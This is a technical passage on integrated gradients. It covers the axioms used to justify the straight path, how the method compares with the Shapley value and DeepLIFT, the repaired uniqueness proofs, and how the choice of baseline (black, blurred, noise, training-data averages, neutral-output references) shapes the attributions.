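The main choice in integrated gradients is to follow a straight path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) tried to justify this path by proof, because they could think of no experiment that separated the faults of an attribution method from the faults of the model or the effects of altering the input. They listed properties, called axioms, that an attribution method should have, and argued that integrated gradients is the only one of the methods following a single path to satisfy them all.

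| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score | For min(x, 5) between 0 and 8, x gets a non-zero score |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | A feature that the function ignores gets a score of zero | For f(x1, x2) = x1², x2 gets 0 |
| Implementation invariance | Networks that compute the same function get the same scores | 2·x and x + x give x the same score |
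| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of functions are the weighted sums of their scores | If x1 scores 2 for f and 3 for g, it scores 5 for f + g |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output | If the output rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores add up to 0.8 |
| Symmetry | Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and their values are equal in both the baseline and the input | For x1·x2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the scores are equal |

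### Two networks that compute the same function

The local gradient fails sensitivity (a) on a plateau. DeepLIFT avoids this by comparing the input with a baseline, but it fails implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two small networks:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The networks differ only in where they subtract 1, and their outputs are always equal. If x1 is at least 1, ReLU(x1) − 1 and ReLU(x1 − 1) both equal x1 − 1. If x1 is below 1, the outer ReLU receives zero or a negative number in both networks and returns 0.

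The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). On the straight path (3α, α), the output stays at 0 until α = 0.5. After that, the derivatives are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2. Their averages over the whole path are 0.5 and −0.5, so integrated gradients gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

DeepLIFT replaces each unit's slope with a ratio, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input between the baseline and the actual input. It multiplies these ratios backwards through the network. In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, a ratio of 1/2. The inner ReLUs have ratios of 1, so the scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU has a ratio of 1. The input to the inner ReLU for x1 rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, a ratio of 2/3, so the scores are 3 × 2/3 = 2 and −1.

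Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the layers. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same in every layer. In f, the outer unit receives 3 from x1 and −1 from x2. Dividing the output of 1 in these proportions gives 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the outer unit receives 2 and −1, which already sum to the output, so the attributions are also 2 and −1.

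This calculation leaves out the constant −1. If the constant also gets a share, both networks give (3, −1), which is the same as gradient × input, but the features' scores add up to 2 instead of 1.

Two other methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, fail sensitivity (a) on the same function. At x1 = 3, raising x2 from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both methods give x2 a score of zero because they discard negative signals on the backward pass through a ReLU.

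Implementation invariance suits the question of what the inputs contributed to the output, but it would be less suitable for an engineer who wants to know how a particular network computes that output.

### Path methods

Integrated gradients belongs to a larger family called path methods. For a path γ(t) that leads from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, the score of feature i is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i(γ(t)) · γ_i′(t) dt,

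where γ_i′(t) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. All path methods satisfy implementation invariance, linearity, completeness and dummy, but they can give very different scores.

For min(1, x1 + x2) between (0, 0) and (1, 1), if neither feature ever moves backwards, each one's score is simply its value at the moment when the sum reaches 1 and both derivatives drop to zero:

| Path | Scores |
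|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | (1, 0) |
| Straight | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Curved, with x2 = x1² | (0.618, 0.382) |
| x2 first, then x1 | (0, 1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues claim that only path methods satisfy those four axioms. They rely on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a joint project, where the function gives the total cost, the features are the participants' demands, and the scores are their shares. Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004) proves directly that additive cost-sharing methods are sums of path methods. A method is additive if each participant's share of two combined costs is the sum of their shares of each cost. In a working paper, Friedman states the result for every additive method that satisfies dummy, and describes each one as a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many.

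Part of the reason comes from the dummy and linearity axioms. If two functions have the same derivative with respect to x1 everywhere, their difference does not depend on x1. Dummy then gives x1 a score of zero for the difference, so linearity gives x1 the same score for both functions. For a given baseline and input, the score of x1 can therefore depend only on the derivative with respect to x1. Path methods have this form because they add up that derivative along a path.

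### Why symmetry favours the straight path

The second step of the argument is a theorem that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, by Lerma and Lucas, tidies up the original proof and illustrates the theorem with the function x1·x2 and paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If we draw a path in a square, with x1 horizontal and x2 vertical, the score of x1 is the area under the path and the score of x2 is the area above it. The areas add up to 1, as completeness requires. For the curve x2 = x1², they are 1/3 and 2/3, although the function is symmetric in the two features.

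A path could bend and still have equal areas on both sides, so the proof uses a function that varies only where the path leaves the diagonal:

1. Suppose that x1 is larger than x2 at some point on the path. Take the longest stretch around that point where this remains true. The features are equal at both ends of the stretch, with a value of a at the start and b at the end.
2. Define c(x) as 0 for x below a, x − a for x between a and b, and b − a for x above b. Let f(x1, x2) = c(x1)·c(x2). Swapping the features never changes f.
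3. Before and after the stretch, f is constant along the path, so neither feature gains any score there.
4. Within the stretch, the path lies below the diagonal. The area above it is larger than the area under it, so x2 gets a higher score than x1.
5. This violates symmetry, so x1 can never get ahead of x2, and by the same argument x2 can never get ahead of x1.

With more than two features, the argument applies to every pair, so all the features have to rise together.

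The proof covers only features that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. The symmetry axiom does not constrain the path from a baseline of (0, 0) to an input of (1, 3), so that path may bend. Lerma and Lucas constructed a rule that bends the path only in such cases and still satisfies the axiom. They call their rule artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

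*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) presents a practical method that also uses a bent path. It includes a proof that the path preserves symmetry, because symmetric features start with equal values and change at equal rates whenever their values are equal. However, the path adapts to the model, whereas Friedman's theorem concerns paths chosen without regard to the model. Two models and their sum can therefore have three different paths, so linearity may fail.

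### The Shapley value as a rival

The symmetry theorem covers only methods that use a single path. An average over several paths can also preserve symmetry. The best-known example is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. For each possible order of the features, one switches them one at a time from their baseline values to their input values and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. This method satisfies all six axioms, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

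Sundararajan and colleagues give the example min(x1, x2) at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight path, x1 is always the smaller feature, so integrated gradients gives it the entire score of 1. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features can be switched from their baseline values to their input values. If x1 is switched first, the output stays at 0 until x2 is switched, so x2 gets the credit. In the other order, x1 gets the credit, so the average is (1/2, 1/2). Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

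| Function | Input | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (1, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| min(1, x1 + x2) | (1, 3) | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| min(x1, x2) | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x1·x2² | (1, 1) | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) |

In these examples, the Shapley value depends only on whether each feature is enough alone or needs the other. Integrated gradients also depends on how much each feature changes and how strongly the function responds along the path from the baseline to the input.

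According to *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021), integrated gradients and the Shapley value each satisfy an axiom that the other does not. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality, which means that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values, as in the second row of the table. The Shapley value satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its score. Integrated gradients can violate demand monotonicity. For min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and x2 fixed at 1, raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 lowers its integrated gradients score from 0.9 to 0 but raises its Shapley value from 0.45 to 0.5.

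That sudden drop is also a stability problem, because a slight change in the input can make integrated gradients transfer nearly all the credit from one feature to another. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn prove in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that kinks from ReLU or max functions can cause these jumps. They also prove that if the gradient varies gradually, the scores change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

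Integrated gradients takes less computation than the Shapley value on large inputs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so the Shapley value takes about 10,000 runs of the network for each order of the features, whereas integrated gradients usually needs at most a few hundred gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the Shapley value could produce artefacts, because mixing parts of the input with parts of the baseline can create off-distribution inputs.

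For tables with a few columns, computing time matters less, and the Shapley value, unlike integrated gradients, also works for decision trees. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) recommend it for that reason in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. They show that the two methods agree on any sum of separate functions of single features, and on simple products such as x1·x2·x3. In simulations with five and eight features, they found that the methods gave different scores but that the differences were not excessive.

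The Shapley value also covers several methods, because the result depends on how one removes a feature (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019, *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*). The version above, which they call Baseline Shapley, substitutes the baseline value. Another version averages the output over all data that share the values of the remaining features, and it can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Their example is f(x1, x2) = x2², with data in which nearly all inputs are (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and a very rare input is (5, 5). At (5, 5), knowing either feature is enough to identify the rare input, whose output is 25 instead of the average of about 2.5. Each feature therefore gets half the difference, about 11.25, although f doesn't use x1. The usual uniqueness theorem still holds for the averages, but the attributions violate the dummy axiom for the model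 itself.

### The gap in the original proof

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn found a different problem with applying Friedman's theorem to networks. The theorem assumes that costs never fall when someone's demand rises and that nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can fall as a feature increases, so attributions must allow negative scores. The theorem also assumes smooth functions, which excludes networks with ReLUs.

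Without the ban on negative shares, a path can move a feature back and forth. For x1·x2, a path could go once around the edge of the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then straight to (1, 1). The loop adds 1 to x2's score, as x2 rises with x1 at 1, and subtracts 1 from x1's score, as x1 falls with x2 at 1. The straight part adds 1/2 to each, so x1 scores −1/2 and x2 scores 3/2. This method satisfies implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, yet it gives x1 a negative score even though raising x1 never lowers the output. No average of monotone paths, on which each feature moves in only one direction, could produce that score. The original claim is therefore false if it is read as a claim about monotone paths.

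*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* repairs the argument by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature gets a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, it leaves only monotone path methods and their averages.

The proof adds a steep linear function to the model so that the sum never decreases, then applies Friedman's theorem to the sum. It can then subtract the linear function because linearity, dummy and completeness already fix the scores of any linear function. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths do not run along kinks. Without the new axiom, it remained open whether every method that satisfies the original four is an average of paths, including wandering ones.

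### Four ways to recover uniqueness

The repaired theorem still allows the Shapley value and many other averages. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of assumptions that leave only integrated gradients:

| Assumptions | Methods compared |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | Methods that follow a single monotone path |
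| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality | All methods with a baseline |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline |
| A rule for products of powers, and continuity | All methods with a baseline, for smooth functions |

Affine scale invariance means that a change of units or zero point, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. The axiom closes the gap that Lerma and Lucas found. If every feature differs from its baseline value, changing units and zero points can turn the baseline into (0, …, 0) and the input into (1, …, 1). Symmetry requires a straight path between these points, and the path remains straight after converting back to the original units. The Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, but the restriction to a single path excludes it.

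Proportionality excludes the Shapley value directly, as the example of min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 3) shows. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the axiom with the example of investors in a common fund. If the fund's return depends only on the total invested, each investor should receive a share in proportion to the amount they put in. They admit that the axiom seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models. For example, if either of two symptoms is enough for a diagnosis, a doctor might reasonably want to credit both equally, even if one has a larger number in the patient's record.

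Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's derivative is at least as large as another's everywhere between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change is at least as large too. The two derivatives of min(1, x1 + x2) are always equal, so the scores per unit at (1, 3) must be equal. Integrated gradients gives 1/4 for both features, but the Shapley value gives 1/2 and 1/6. For ReLU networks, the proof requires either non-decreasing positivity or a version of this axiom that allows for kinks.

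The rule for products of powers divides the credit in proportion to the exponents. With a baseline of zero, x1¹⁰⁰·x2 equals 2¹⁰¹ at (2, 2). The rule assigns 100/101 of this to x1 and 1/101 to x2, while the Shapley value gives each half. Continuity then extends the rule to other smooth functions, which sums of such products can approximate. The rule for products is close to assuming the conclusion, since it gives these products exactly the same scores as integrated gradients does.

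None of the four characterisations of integrated gradients fixes the path in advance, although Sarpong and Commey write that they all do. The result based on symmetry and affine scale invariance compares single paths, but it derives the straight line rather than assuming it. The other three results do not assume a path. Their weakness is that someone who prefers the Shapley value can reject the axiom that excludes it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and treat the additional axioms as a guide to where integrated gradients is preferable.

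### What the axioms leave open

None of these results determines the baseline, because every axiom takes it as given. Sarpong and Commey give the example of x1·x2 at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) with a baseline of (0, 0), but (0, 1) with a baseline of (1, 0), because x1 is the same at that baseline and at the input. Both attributions satisfy all six axioms. The axioms also do not require a single baseline. The average of these two attributions is (1/4, 3/4), and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn show that averages over baselines satisfy corresponding versions of the axioms.

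The user also has to choose how to represent the features. Affine scale invariance covers a change of units, but not a change from the side of a square field to its area. Suppose a model outputs x1·x2, where x1 is the side. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), integrated gradients gives each feature a score of 1/2. If the table records the area u = x1² instead, the same output is √u·x2, and the scores become 1/3 for u and 2/3 for x2. The Shapley values remain 1/2 each, because they depend only on the outputs at combinations of baseline and input values.

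Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the axioms rule out artefacts of the attribution method. They do rule out errors that break an axiom, such as DeepLIFT giving different scores to networks that compute the same function, but an attribution can satisfy every axiom and still be useless. For example, if the baseline is the input itself, integrated gradients satisfies the axioms but gives every feature a score of zero. With a better baseline, the axioms guarantee that the scores divide the change in output consistently, but not that they predict what will happen when someone changes a feature. An impossibility theorem limits how well complete and linear methods can predict this.

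## Which baseline to compare with

Integrated gradients divides the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, so the baseline x′ determines which difference is explained. For min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature a score of 0.5. With a baseline of (0, 1), both features score 0, because the output is already 1 at the baseline and stays at 1 as x1 rises. Both results are valid, since the output is higher with both features than with neither, but no higher than with x2 alone.

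A feature's attribution also contains the factor x_i − x′_i, so a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero. This is a problem when that value is evidence for the output. Suppose a classifier gives photographs a "night" score equal to 1 minus their average brightness, where black is 0 and white is 1. A completely black photograph gets the maximum score of 1. With a black baseline, all of its pixels get an attribution of zero. With a white baseline, the score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph, and each pixel gets an equal share of that increase.

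Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show the same effect on real photographs in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the label "killer whale". Any other single-colour baseline has the same weakness. They add that this follows from the purpose of a baseline, which is to represent missing features that a method should not credit.

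Their medical example is a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it would get a score of 0. Less extreme values can get even more misleading scores. Suppose the predicted risk is 5 − x when blood sugar x is below 5. A patient with a value of 2 has a risk of 3, compared with 5 at the baseline of 0, so blood sugar gets a score of −2, as if it had protected the patient. With a healthy baseline of 5, the score is +3.

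### What each baseline treats as absent

| Baseline | What "absent" means | Main weakness | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant colour | Every pixel has that colour | Pixels of that colour get no credit | None |
| Average of the data | Every feature has its average value | The combination may never occur | One pass over the data |
| Blurred copy of the image | Fine detail is missing | Smooth areas get little credit | Choosing the amount of blur |
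| Random noise | Every pixel has an arbitrary value | Some pixels match the baseline by chance | Repeated draws |
| Maximum-distance image | Every pixel is as different as possible | The baseline depends heavily on the input | None |
| Zero embedding or padding token | No word is present | The model may still react to it | None |
| Contrasting example | The feature has that example's value | Shared features get no credit | Choosing the example |
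| Sample of training examples | The feature's value is unknown | The scores average many different comparisons | Many more gradients |

Sturmfels and colleagues tried to fix the colour problem directly with the maximum-distance image. In this baseline, each pixel is set to whichever end of the permitted range is further from its original value, so on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.3 becomes 1 and 0.8 becomes 0. Every pixel in the photograph then differs from the baseline by at least half the range. But the baseline is a crude negative that still contains a lot of information about the photograph, so the attribution no longer compares the photograph with a lack of information.

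A blurred copy of the image, used as a baseline, is closer to what people mean by missing information. The idea comes from Fong and Vedaldi's masks. However, a clear blue sky looks almost the same after blurring, so its pixels get scores near zero even if the classifier relies on the colour blue.

A random-noise baseline can follow a uniform distribution over all permitted pixel values or a normal distribution centred on the image itself. With the normal distribution, the amount of noise matters, because a baseline too close to the input can lie on the same plateau as the input. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, any baseline of 1 or more gives a score of zero, just as the local gradient does. Averaging over many normally distributed baselines is closely related to SmoothGrad, with two main differences. SmoothGrad takes gradients only at the noisy copies of the image, not at points between them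 and the image. Its gradient × input version also multiplies by the whole noisy input instead of by the noise alone.

What a baseline of zeros means depends on the type of data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) examines models that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It compares a baseline of zeros, which represents no signal, with random noise that has the same mean and variance as the training data but lacks its patterns over time. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) warn that baselines of zeros are often meaningless in medicine.

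Language models represent each word, or piece of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. The zero-embedding baseline replaces every number with zero. The resulting lists usually correspond to no word, so the model has probably never received such a text. Another baseline consists entirely of padding tokens, the placeholders that fill unused positions when a program processes texts of different lengths together. This is also an unusual text, because in training padding usually appears only at one end of a text, and many models ignore those positions. Neither baseline was neutral in Carter and colleagues' test on beer reviews, where both changed the predicted rating more than the average embedding did. Both also keep the length of the text unchanged, so the method can't attribute any of the output to length. Some studies of language models avoid these problems by using a second prompt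 as the baseline.

A chosen example can also serve as the baseline for other data. A rejected loan applicant could be compared with an approved one, and a scan with an earlier scan of the same patient. The baseline is then a real input, and the comparison is easy to state. But the scores apply only to that pair. If both applicants have the same income, income gets a score of zero even if it strongly affects the model's output.

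### Zero depends on how the data are stored

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues showed in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) that a baseline of zeros can give different attributions for what is effectively the same prediction. They trained a network to classify handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same images with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that the values ran from −1 to 0. To compensate, they changed only the bias of each unit in the first layer, which is the constant that the unit adds to its weighted inputs. If a unit has weights w and bias b, and m is the shift, the new bias is b − w·m, because

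w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b.

Every unit therefore has the same activity as before, and the two networks make identical predictions and have identical gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that their attributions should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

The local gradient passed the test. Gradient × input failed because it multiplies the unchanged gradient by a changed pixel value. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image, defined as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value in the dataset. Applying SmoothGrad to these methods did not change which ones passed.

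For example, subtracting 1 from both features turns the two-feature function min(1, x1 + x2) into min(1, u1 + u2 + 2), and the input (1, 1) becomes (0, 0). A baseline of zeros is now identical to the input, so both features score 0 instead of 0.5. The original baseline is (−1, −1) in the new units, and using it restores the scores of 0.5.

In a harder version of the test, the researchers added the same checkerboard pattern to every image and adjusted the biases again. The pattern appeared in the attributions for every integrated-gradients baseline they tried, including the black image. They also designed a shift based on a hand-drawn cat to make gradient × input give a misleading result.

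These failures come from the baseline, not the integral. Adding the same shift m to both the input and the baseline changes neither their difference nor the gradients between them. In the checkerboard test, a black baseline with the checkerboard added would therefore have given the original scores. This is the same requirement as affine scale invariance, which integrated gradients satisfies if the baseline is converted along with the data. In practice, a user who accepts a default baseline of zeros may not know what zeros represent. In the digit network with values from −1 to 0, they represent a white image. Kindermans and colleagues point out that such mistakes are harder to notice in audio and text, where people can't easily check the result by eye.

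### Averaging over training examples

Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging integrated gradients over many. Usually these are examples from the training data. The score of feature i is

EG_i(x) = E[(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))],

where E is the average over baselines x′ drawn from the data and values of α drawn evenly between 0 and 1. To estimate it, a program repeats three steps k times and averages the results:

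1. Draw a training example x′ and a random α.
2. Compute the gradient at the point α of the way from x′ to x.
3. Multiply the gradient by x − x′, feature by feature.

Each repetition needs only one gradient, because a single average covers both the baselines and the points on the paths. By completeness, the expected gradients add up to f(x) minus the average output over the data.

Averaging the scores over several baselines is different from using the average input as the baseline. Suppose the model is min(1, x1 + x2), the input to explain is (1, 1), and the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common. Only the baseline (0, 0) gives non-zero scores, 0.5 for each feature, so expected gradients gives each feature 0.5/4 = 0.125. These scores sum to 0.25, which is the difference between the output at (1, 1), 1, and the average output, 0.75. The average input is (0.5, 0.5), where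 the output is also 1, so using it as a single baseline gives both features a score of zero.

The scores also depend on how the features vary together. If the dataset contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), in equal numbers, each feature gets 0.25 for the same function at the same input. A user therefore has to choose a dataset instead of a baseline, and Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether this only postpones the problem.

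They prefer the training data to random noise as a model of missing values, because noise treats neighbouring pixels as independent, which they are not in real images. Expected gradients also reduces the colour problem, since a black pixel differs from the corresponding pixel in most training images. But in a linear model with coefficient w, a feature's expected gradient is w times its difference from the average, so a feature at its average value still gets zero attribution.

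The method also takes more computation. With 500 samples, its scores were further from their correct total than those of ordinary integrated gradients with 500 steps.

*FRInGe* (2026) reviews other ways to choose a set of baselines. Shapley Integrated Gradients samples baselines so that the result comes closer to the Shapley value. In particle physics, Bardhan and colleagues averaged over background events and obtained more meaningful attributions than with a baseline of zeros. Background events are a natural reference there because the task is to distinguish a rare signal from these ordinary collisions. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* samples baselines from the path between an initial baseline and the input.

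### Comparisons between baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues compared their baselines on 1,000 photographs that the classifier Inception V4 had labelled correctly. They ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones and measured how quickly the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they replaced the pixels with blurred ones, but using blur for both the baseline and the replacement may have favoured it.

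They then replaced a whole box of pixels around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about equally on this test, and only slightly better than a random map, perhaps because the main object is usually near the middle of a photograph. They did not say which baseline was best. They had used the same number of samples for every baseline, although some need more than others, and had chosen the amounts of blur and noise somewhat arbitrarily.

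*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found that the baseline alone had a large effect on integrated gradients. It tested the method on 500 ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet18, using DiffID, a score based on how the output changes as pixels are inserted and deleted, where higher is better. The score was 0.156 with a zero image as the baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred one. Two methods that take different paths to the input depended less on the baseline.

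If some baselines work better than others, a method could give them more weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, do this separately for each image:

1. Compute integrated gradients with each baseline in a small set.
2. For each baseline, find how many of the highest-scoring pixels have to be masked to reduce the class score to a chosen fraction of its original value.
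3. Give each baseline a weight proportional to 1 divided by that number.
4. Add up the attributions with these weights.

For example, if 100 pixels are enough with a black baseline and 400 with a white one, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A binary search needs few tests, but it assumes that the class score falls steadily as more pixels disappear. This can fail because some pixels are evidence against the class.

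Tran and colleagues used six baselines: black, white, the image's median colour, the average colour of its corners and two random images. On seven image classifiers, they compared their method, which chooses a weight for each baseline, with an equal-weight average of such baselines. Their method improved the results by 19% to 36% on a deletion test, which measures how quickly the score falls as the highest-ranked pixels disappear. This test favours the method, because the method chooses its weights by almost the same criterion. It improved overlap with a reference region by 6% to 19%.

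The weights also make the question harder to state, because they differ from image to image. The scores add up to the output minus a weighted average of the baseline outputs, so the explanations of two photographs may be relative to different mixtures of black, white and noise. Linearity can also fail, because the weights depend on the model.

### A neutral prediction has many possible inputs

Another approach is to choose the baseline by the model's output. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020), in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, instead use a baseline whose output is the value at which the decision changes. If a bank approves loans above a predicted repayment probability of 0.6, this neutral value is 0.6, and the attribution scores explain why an applicant is above or below it.

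However, many inputs can have the same output. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, argues that a neutral prediction therefore defines a set of inputs, and that choosing one point from it is arbitrary. Izzo and colleagues get a single point by assuming that each feature always moves the output in one direction. Hentschel objects that this point can be far from any real data, and gives the example of a simulated regression where it lies in a corner with few data points.

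With integrated gradients, the choice of point can change the result considerably. In the example with four equally common inputs, the average output of min(1, x1 + x2) is 0.75. If 0.75 counts as neutral, every point with x1 + x2 = 0.75 is a neutral baseline. For the input (1, 1), three of them give:

| Neutral baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| (0.375, 0.375) | 0.125 | 0.125 |
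| (0, 0.75) | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Each pair of scores adds up to 0.25, so neutrality fixes the total but not the division.

Hentschel uses the average output as the neutral value and real data as the reference inputs. For a model with a single output, the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's average output over the data.
2. Select a fixed number of examples whose outputs are closest to that average.
3. Move this selection up or down the range of outputs until its own average is as close as possible to the neutral value.
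4. Compute Shapley values with the selected examples as the references.

The whole dataset has the same average output as Hentschel's references, so a Shapley explanation relative to either has the same total. But using the whole dataset includes comparisons with inputs whose outputs are far above or below the average, whereas each of Hentschel's references is close to neutral. Hentschel's selection also involves no random sampling, so repeating the analysis gives the same references. A companion paper applies the principle to integrated gradients.

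For a classifier with several classes, the method first subtracts the average logit from each logit. It then selects examples whose adjusted logits are close to the average for all classes at once. When all classes share one set of references, each feature's scores add up to zero across the classes, so support for one class is matched by evidence against others.

Hentschel acknowledges that the mixtures of input and reference that Shapley values require may be unrealistic or far from neutral, and that there may be few examples near the neutral output. In the two-feature data there are none, because all four inputs have outputs of 0 or 1. The procedure then has to include examples further away, so Hentschel recommends reporting the number of references and how close their average output is to neutral.

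The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the total attribution. Suppose a bank's average prediction is 0.8, its approval threshold is 0.6, and an applicant scores 0.7. The applicant's attributions add up to −0.1 relative to the average, but +0.1 relative to the threshold. Hentschel prefers the average as the default, but allows users to replace it with a threshold when that fits their question.

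### A baseline chosen from the input alone

*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) rejects choosing a baseline by its output. Its main example is DETR, a network that locates objects in images. For each object, DETR produces class scores and the coordinates of a box. A natural zero is a probability of zero for a class score and the edge of the image for a coordinate. But DETR still predicts boxes and class scores for a black image, and it is practically impossible to find an image that brings all these outputs to zero. The paper suggests that the problem went unnoticed because image classifiers end with a softmax, which makes probabilities near zero easy to obtain.

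Cui and Fan's rule is to choose a baseline input and accept whatever output it produces. The attribution then uses the difference between the actual input and the baseline to explain the difference between their outputs. For a box, this means explaining how far each edge moved from its position with the baseline image. Users can choose any baseline image to suit the comparison they want, but Cui and Fan recommend a black image by default.

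The rule also applies when the features are the activities of units inside the network. Some gradient-based methods implicitly compare these activities with zero, although there may be no image that makes them all zero. Cui and Fan instead run the black image through the first part of the network and use the resulting activities as the baseline, so the baseline corresponds to an actual image.

Their objection to output-based baselines is convincing for networks with several outputs, but their case for a black baseline is weaker. They argue that people and models both understand images through pixel values, with zero as the implicit reference. But the test by Kindermans and colleagues shows that an equivalent network can represent white as zero.

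Their experiments don't test this default either. They measure attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output. On 1,194 photographs, the average error for DETR's class logits was 15.8 for ODAM, an existing method that uses a single gradient. It was 2.7 for integrated gradients on the same internal features, and 0.5 on features closer to the output. These figures show that the error shrinks with more steps and when less of the network is left to explain. With enough steps, every baseline satisfies completeness, so a small error isn't evidence that black is a better baseline than white.

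### One neutral baseline or a choice for the user

One argument for a standard neutral baseline is that if every applicant's scores use the same baseline, a bank can compare them and a second analyst can reproduce them. A standard also makes it harder to choose a baseline to get a desired result. Without one, a lender that wanted to hide the effect of age could compare an applicant with someone of the same age, and age would get a score of zero.

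The argument for letting users choose the baseline is that people ask different questions about the same prediction. A rejected applicant may want to know what separated her from applicants who were only just approved, while an auditor may want to know how she differs from the average applicant. These questions require different baselines. Hentschel accepts much of this argument, since any set of references corresponds to some question, and the set should match the one the analyst meant to ask. The user's choice still needs some limits. At a minimum, an explanation should state the baseline and the model's output for it, so that readers can see which difference the scores explain.

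Evidence can settle part of the disagreement. We can check the model's output at a baseline, how closely the baseline resembles real data, and how much the scores change when another baseline is drawn from the same distribution. It is harder to test whether the resulting attribution is right. Higgs and colleagues could calculate reference scores for integrated gradients from the Lorenz equations, but those scores also depend on a baseline. Comparing a network's scores with them can reveal errors in the network or the calculation, but not whether the baseline was the right one.

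*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) comes closer with an experiment on handwritten digits. The researchers built a decision tree of "and" and "or" rules, whose structure determines the true Shapley value of each feature. Baseline values learned by their method gave more accurate results than the alternatives they tested. The experiment works because the rules define what it means for a feature to be absent. In a second example, about predicting income, the researchers call it abnormal that a capital gain of zero received a large positive score for earning over $50,000 a year. That judgement relies on what people expect the model to do, and the model may have learned something else.

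A more decisive experiment would test baselines on the questions users ask, such as which change would bring a rejected applicant up to the approval threshold, or why one scan received a higher risk score than another. Researchers could show each group of participants attributions with a different baseline, ask them to answer these questions, and check their answers by running the model. If one baseline led to the best answers for most questions, that would support a common standard, but if the best baseline changed with the question, users should choose the baseline.

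## Whether the path from baseline to input avoids saturation

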